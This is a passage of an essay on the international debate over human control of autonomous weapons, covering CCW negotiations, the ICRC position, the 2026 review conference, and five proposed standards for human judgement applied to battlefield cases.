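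The UN's expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Early in 2026, some participants complained that the draft had lost wording on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The July draft had such wording, and its paragraph 36 required human judgement and control, with four measures for putting this into practice.

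At the final session, the phrase became "control and human judgment", which left "control" without the word "human" in front of it. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey said for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require "constant direct human control", another United Nations transcript shows.

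The group adopted its report in September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the group's chair explained that the requirement was meant to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Austria regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were lost. A 2026 report in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, also described the loss of phrases on human control and protection. Human Rights Watch still thought the text was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

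The phrase the group settled on leaves open whether and when anyone has to deliberate. But another part of the July draft prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Somebody therefore has to anticipate those effects before launch, and for a new weapon in an unfamiliar town that probably takes deliberation.

### The Red Cross position

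In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that apply force against people. It wanted limits on all the others, including limits on duration, area and scale that were partly meant "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". It also asked for effective supervision, so that a person could intervene or switch the weapon off in time.

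The ICRC ties judgement to a specific attack, which is stricter than the American position, but it does not ask anyone to deliberate when the weapon fires. A commander who knows what a weapon will target, where and for how long can judge the attack before launch. A supervisor can then stop the attack if circumstances change.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) repeats much of this position. It welcomes the July draft as a basis for negotiations but proposes two additions: a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and a rule limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus carrying soldiers is a military objective because of its use, and it may be full of civilians by the time a weapon finds it,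 while a tank is much less likely to stop being a military objective.

Under the first addition, the armed robot that joined the patrol would be illegal however well it performed, while Mills could still shoot at gunmen. The ICRC's argument is partly practical, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on people who are wounded or surrendering. If a weapon became better than soldiers at recognising surrender, that argument would weaken, and the ban would depend more on the ICRC's ethical objection.

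### What the Geneva conference decided

At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, a clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the conference works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was cut back during the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both had been removed.

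The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving its legal status open. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), government experts will report back in 2028. The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The dispute was mainly about whether any rules would bind states, so the conference did not settle what human judgement requires. For at least the next two years, each government will largely decide that for itself.

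### Where else could judgement come in?

Amoroso and Tamburrini would vary the required control with the weapon and its mission. They want a person to catch malfunctions, answer for the outcome, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. "Bridge rules" would match each mission to one of their five levels of control, based on features such as whether the weapon is defending or attacking, whether it targets people or objects, how predictable its surroundings are and how long it operates. By default, a person would choose the target. States could agree on exceptions, such as a missile defence system that a person supervises and can veto.

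With this graded model, policy can treat a ship's defences differently from a weapon used over a city. But the model's levels describe how people and software divide the work, so they are a poor measure of how well people do their part. An operator who always picks the top item on a list counts as choosing the target, just like one who spends ten minutes on each item.

Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, has proposed "advance control directives", modelled on those in which patients record what treatment they want if they later cannot decide. Before a mission, commanders would set out what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that nobody could stay alert. The document would record their deliberation and make clear who was answerable for it.

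The medical comparison is useful partly because its problems show what limits an advance control directive would need. A patient decides about her own body, but a commander authorises force against people who haven't agreed to it. In 2004 Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued that living wills mostly fail, partly because people can't predict what they will want in illnesses they have never had. Commanders may find it just as hard to predict a battle. Doctors can interpret a vague directive at the bedside, but a weapon can follow only what engineers have built into it. An advance control directive would therefore need an expiry time and a list of changes that would cancel it.

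One argument from West Point, the US Army's academy, is that people exercise control over a weapon when they design and test it, train its users, write its rules of engagement and plan a mission, as well as when they launch it. The July draft of the UN text had similar requirements, including tests in realistic and varied conditions.

The life-cycle view explains the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 better than one that considers only the operator, because much of what went wrong happened before the crews had to decide. But if everyone from the engineer to the gunner shares control, each of them can assume somebody else checked the target. A life-cycle policy needs to name a person responsible for each decision, including the last one before the attack.

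### Five standards and five cases

A government could adopt any of five standards:

- Deliberation on every attack: a person weighs the reasons for and against each attack shortly before it happens.
- Informed decision: a person consciously decides to attack and knows enough about the target, the surroundings and the weapon.
- Withholdable response: a person may use a trained response if it follows the relevant reasons and she can withhold it.
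- Advance deliberation: people weigh the reasons beforehand, and nobody has to judge the attack when it happens.
- Certified performance: tests show that the soldier, crew or weapon follows the law at least as well as soldiers generally do. This extends Heller's proposal for weapons to people.

The table applies them to five cases. The soldier in the ambush has Mills's training, and so does the soldier clearing a house with civilians inside. The second soldier has a fraction of a second in each room, but her squad leader thought before ordering the entry. The air-defence crew has ten seconds and a screen showing the computer's classification. The analyst works hours before the strike, with ten minutes for each target and other sources to consult. The munition spends up to six hours searching an area for enemy radars, and nobody can call it back.

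| Case | Deliberation on every attack | Informed decision | Withholdable response | Advance deliberation | Certified performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambush | Fails | Disputed | Meets | Meets | Meets if tests include people she should spare |
| House | Disputed | Probably meets | Meets | Meets | Meets if tests include civilians close to gunmen |
| Air defence | Fails | Disputed | Fails without a second source | Meets | Meets if tests include friendly aircraft and false tracks |
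| Analyst | Meets if she uses the time | Meets if she uses the other sources | Disputed | Meets | Meets if tests cover her and the software together |
| Munition | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Meets | Meets if tests resemble the search area |

Whether the house entry and the munition launch pass the test of deliberation depends on what counts as one attack. If the whole entry is one attack, the squad leader deliberated about it, but if each shot is a separate attack, nobody did. Likewise, the launch may be a single attack, or each radar the munition strikes may be a separate one. The cases differ because, after the deliberation, the soldier can look at whoever is in the room, while the commander can't see what the munition has detected.

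The age of the commander's information therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the area is clear at launch, but civilian vehicles that the munition would mistake for a radar arrive at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/10), or about 1.7 per cent for a ten-minute search and 45 per cent for a six-hour search. The commander may have deliberated equally well in both cases, so a policy that treats the launch as the attack also needs a strict limit on search time.

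Whether the munition meets the "informed decision" requirement is disputed for a similar reason. The commander knows what type of object the munition will attack but not which one. Horowitz and Scharre ask for enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful. Knowing the type could be enough if the munition flies over open sea for ten minutes, but is very unlikely to be enough if it flies over a town for six hours.

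Whether the soldier in the ambush met this standard depends on what "conscious" means. She was awake, knew she was shooting and meant to hit the gunmen, so she met it if the word means no more than that. She may not have met it if she had to be aware of deciding before her finger moved, and no inspector could find out whether she was. A government that adopts this standard should say which meaning it intends.

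The air-defence crew makes a conscious decision, but it may not be an informed one if the crew has little to go on besides the computer's classification, as was the case for the crew that shot down the British Tornado. A crew would be much better informed if it knew which aircraft the computer tends to misclassify and had a separate feed of friendly flights. Ten seconds might be enough to check the computer's classification against the feed. The feed could also give the crew a reason, independent of the computer, to withhold fire.

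The analyst can reject a target, so in one sense she can withhold her response. But a school bus may stop outside the building two hours after she approves the strike. If a pilot or another operator has a live view and can cancel the strike, that person and the analyst can meet the standard together. If nobody looks again, she can withhold her response only until she approves the strike.

The munition raises the parity argument again. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a whole system, machines included, to track human reasons. If the munition would turn away from a radar beside a crowded market, its defenders can say that it tracks the relevant reasons. But no person withholds the attack, so the munition does not meet the standard as worded. The ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature would reduce the number of reasons the weapon has to recognise but would not eliminate them,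 since a military radar on a hospital roof would still qualify as a military objective by nature.

### What would a military have to show?

An inspector can't observe judgement directly, so each standard needs evidence that a military could produce. The table suggests possible evidence. The Cove offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

| Standard | Time allowed | Information shown | Stopping ability | Feedback | Error rates |
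|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation on every attack | A minimum for each attack, with logs | Evidence for and against the target | Power to refuse and abort | Reviews of the reasons people recorded | How often deliberation corrected a mistake |
| Informed decision | Enough to take in the facts | Target, surroundings, and the weapon's mode and likely effects | Power to refuse | Spot checks of what operators knew | How often they misread the situation |
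| Withholdable response | Enough to see a reason and stop | Direct cues, or a source independent of the software | Exercises in which the scene changes late | Prompt results for shots fired and shots withheld | Wrongful shots and missed threats, counted separately |
| Advance deliberation | Ample before the mission, none during it | What planners knew, and when it expires | Built-in limits on area, duration and number of attacks | Reports to planners after each mission | How often conditions broke the plan's assumptions |
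| Certified performance | The same in tests as in combat | The same in tests as in combat | A way to halt every copy of a faulty weapon | Continued checks after approval | Rates for each kind of error, and whether errors cluster |

Low error rates take many tests to establish. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a soldier shoots fewer than one in a hundred of the people she should spare, testers need to see her spare 299 such people in a row, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. To show a rate below one in a thousand, they need about 3,000. A soldier who spares everybody in 20 such encounters could still have a true error rate of almost 14 per cent.

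An army could pool the results of many soldiers and certify their training course, but a good average could then mask the results of a soldier like Ortega. Testers can run a weapon's software through 3,000 simulated encounters overnight, which is an advantage of machines as long as the simulation resembles the street where the weapon will operate.

Requiring deliberation before every attack would rule out most infantry combat, but supporters of the requirement could exempt soldiers in immediate danger. A better objection is that the requirement can fail even when people have plenty of time, if they spend it consulting the same outdated record, as the reviewers of the Minab target may have done.

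Requiring an informed decision avoids that mistake because the person must know the facts, but the facts don't have to affect the decision. Ortega may know that the man he is shooting has a rifle, and he would still fire if the man dropped it.

Ortega's training also meets the standard of advance deliberation, if his instructors thought hard about it. Every case in the table meets it too, including the six-hour search. Armies have little reason to change anything under this standard, because nearly everything they already do meets it, as would most of what they might build.

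Supporters of certified performance can reply that they care about results. But a certificate is evidence of how a weapon performed in past tests, and an enemy will try to create conditions the testers left out. The weapon may attack many times before anyone discovers that the certificate no longer applies.

A standard that requires a person to be able to withhold the response catches Ortega, the Patriot crews and the analyst whose approvals nobody revisits. It is weakest on proportionality because, although a soldier can learn to stop for a child, she can't learn a cue for when the expected harm to civilians becomes excessive. Requiring a person also needs a separate justification, since a machine might one day recognise the same reasons to stop and do so as reliably.

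### Combining the standards

A workable policy would require that whoever fires be able to hold back, and that people deliberate beforehand as far as time permits. It might read: "People must weigh the reasons for and against an attack whenever the situation allows. Nobody may rely on a trained response, or on a weapon, unless tests have shown that it will usually stop when there is good reason to."

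Under this rule, the soldier in the ambush need not deliberate, but her army must show that she has practised holding fire. The squad leader in the house must also have considered beforehand what to do if gunmen are among families, because weighing those lives will be hardest once the shooting starts. The air-defence crew needs a second source of information and practice with false tracks. When even a good crew is too slow to stop a salvo of missiles, states could allow an automatic defence within a small area that they have warned aircraft to avoid.

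The analyst has time, so she must deliberate using evidence that the software did not supply, and someone must check the target again before the strike. Whoever launches a munition that searches for targets must deliberate about the particular area and keep the search short. The munition must also pass tests showing that it holds fire when it should. A commander's careful thought at the start should not be enough to permit a six-hour search.

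The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be a sensible addition for now. Unlike a weapon that targets radars, one that targets people has to recognise surrender, injury and a child with a toy gun, and states have not agreed on how to test for that. A government that accepts the ethical objection would keep the ban even if weapons passed such tests.

Commanders could abuse this rule by creating the time pressure themselves. If people have to deliberate only when time permits, a commander can set a quota of 80 targets an hour and then say there was no time. What the policy requires should therefore depend on who created the deadline. A ship's crew with ten seconds to respond to an incoming missile did not choose that deadline. But if the deadline comes from a quota, the commander should have to show why the targets could not wait, and answer for the checks that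 the analysts had no time to make.
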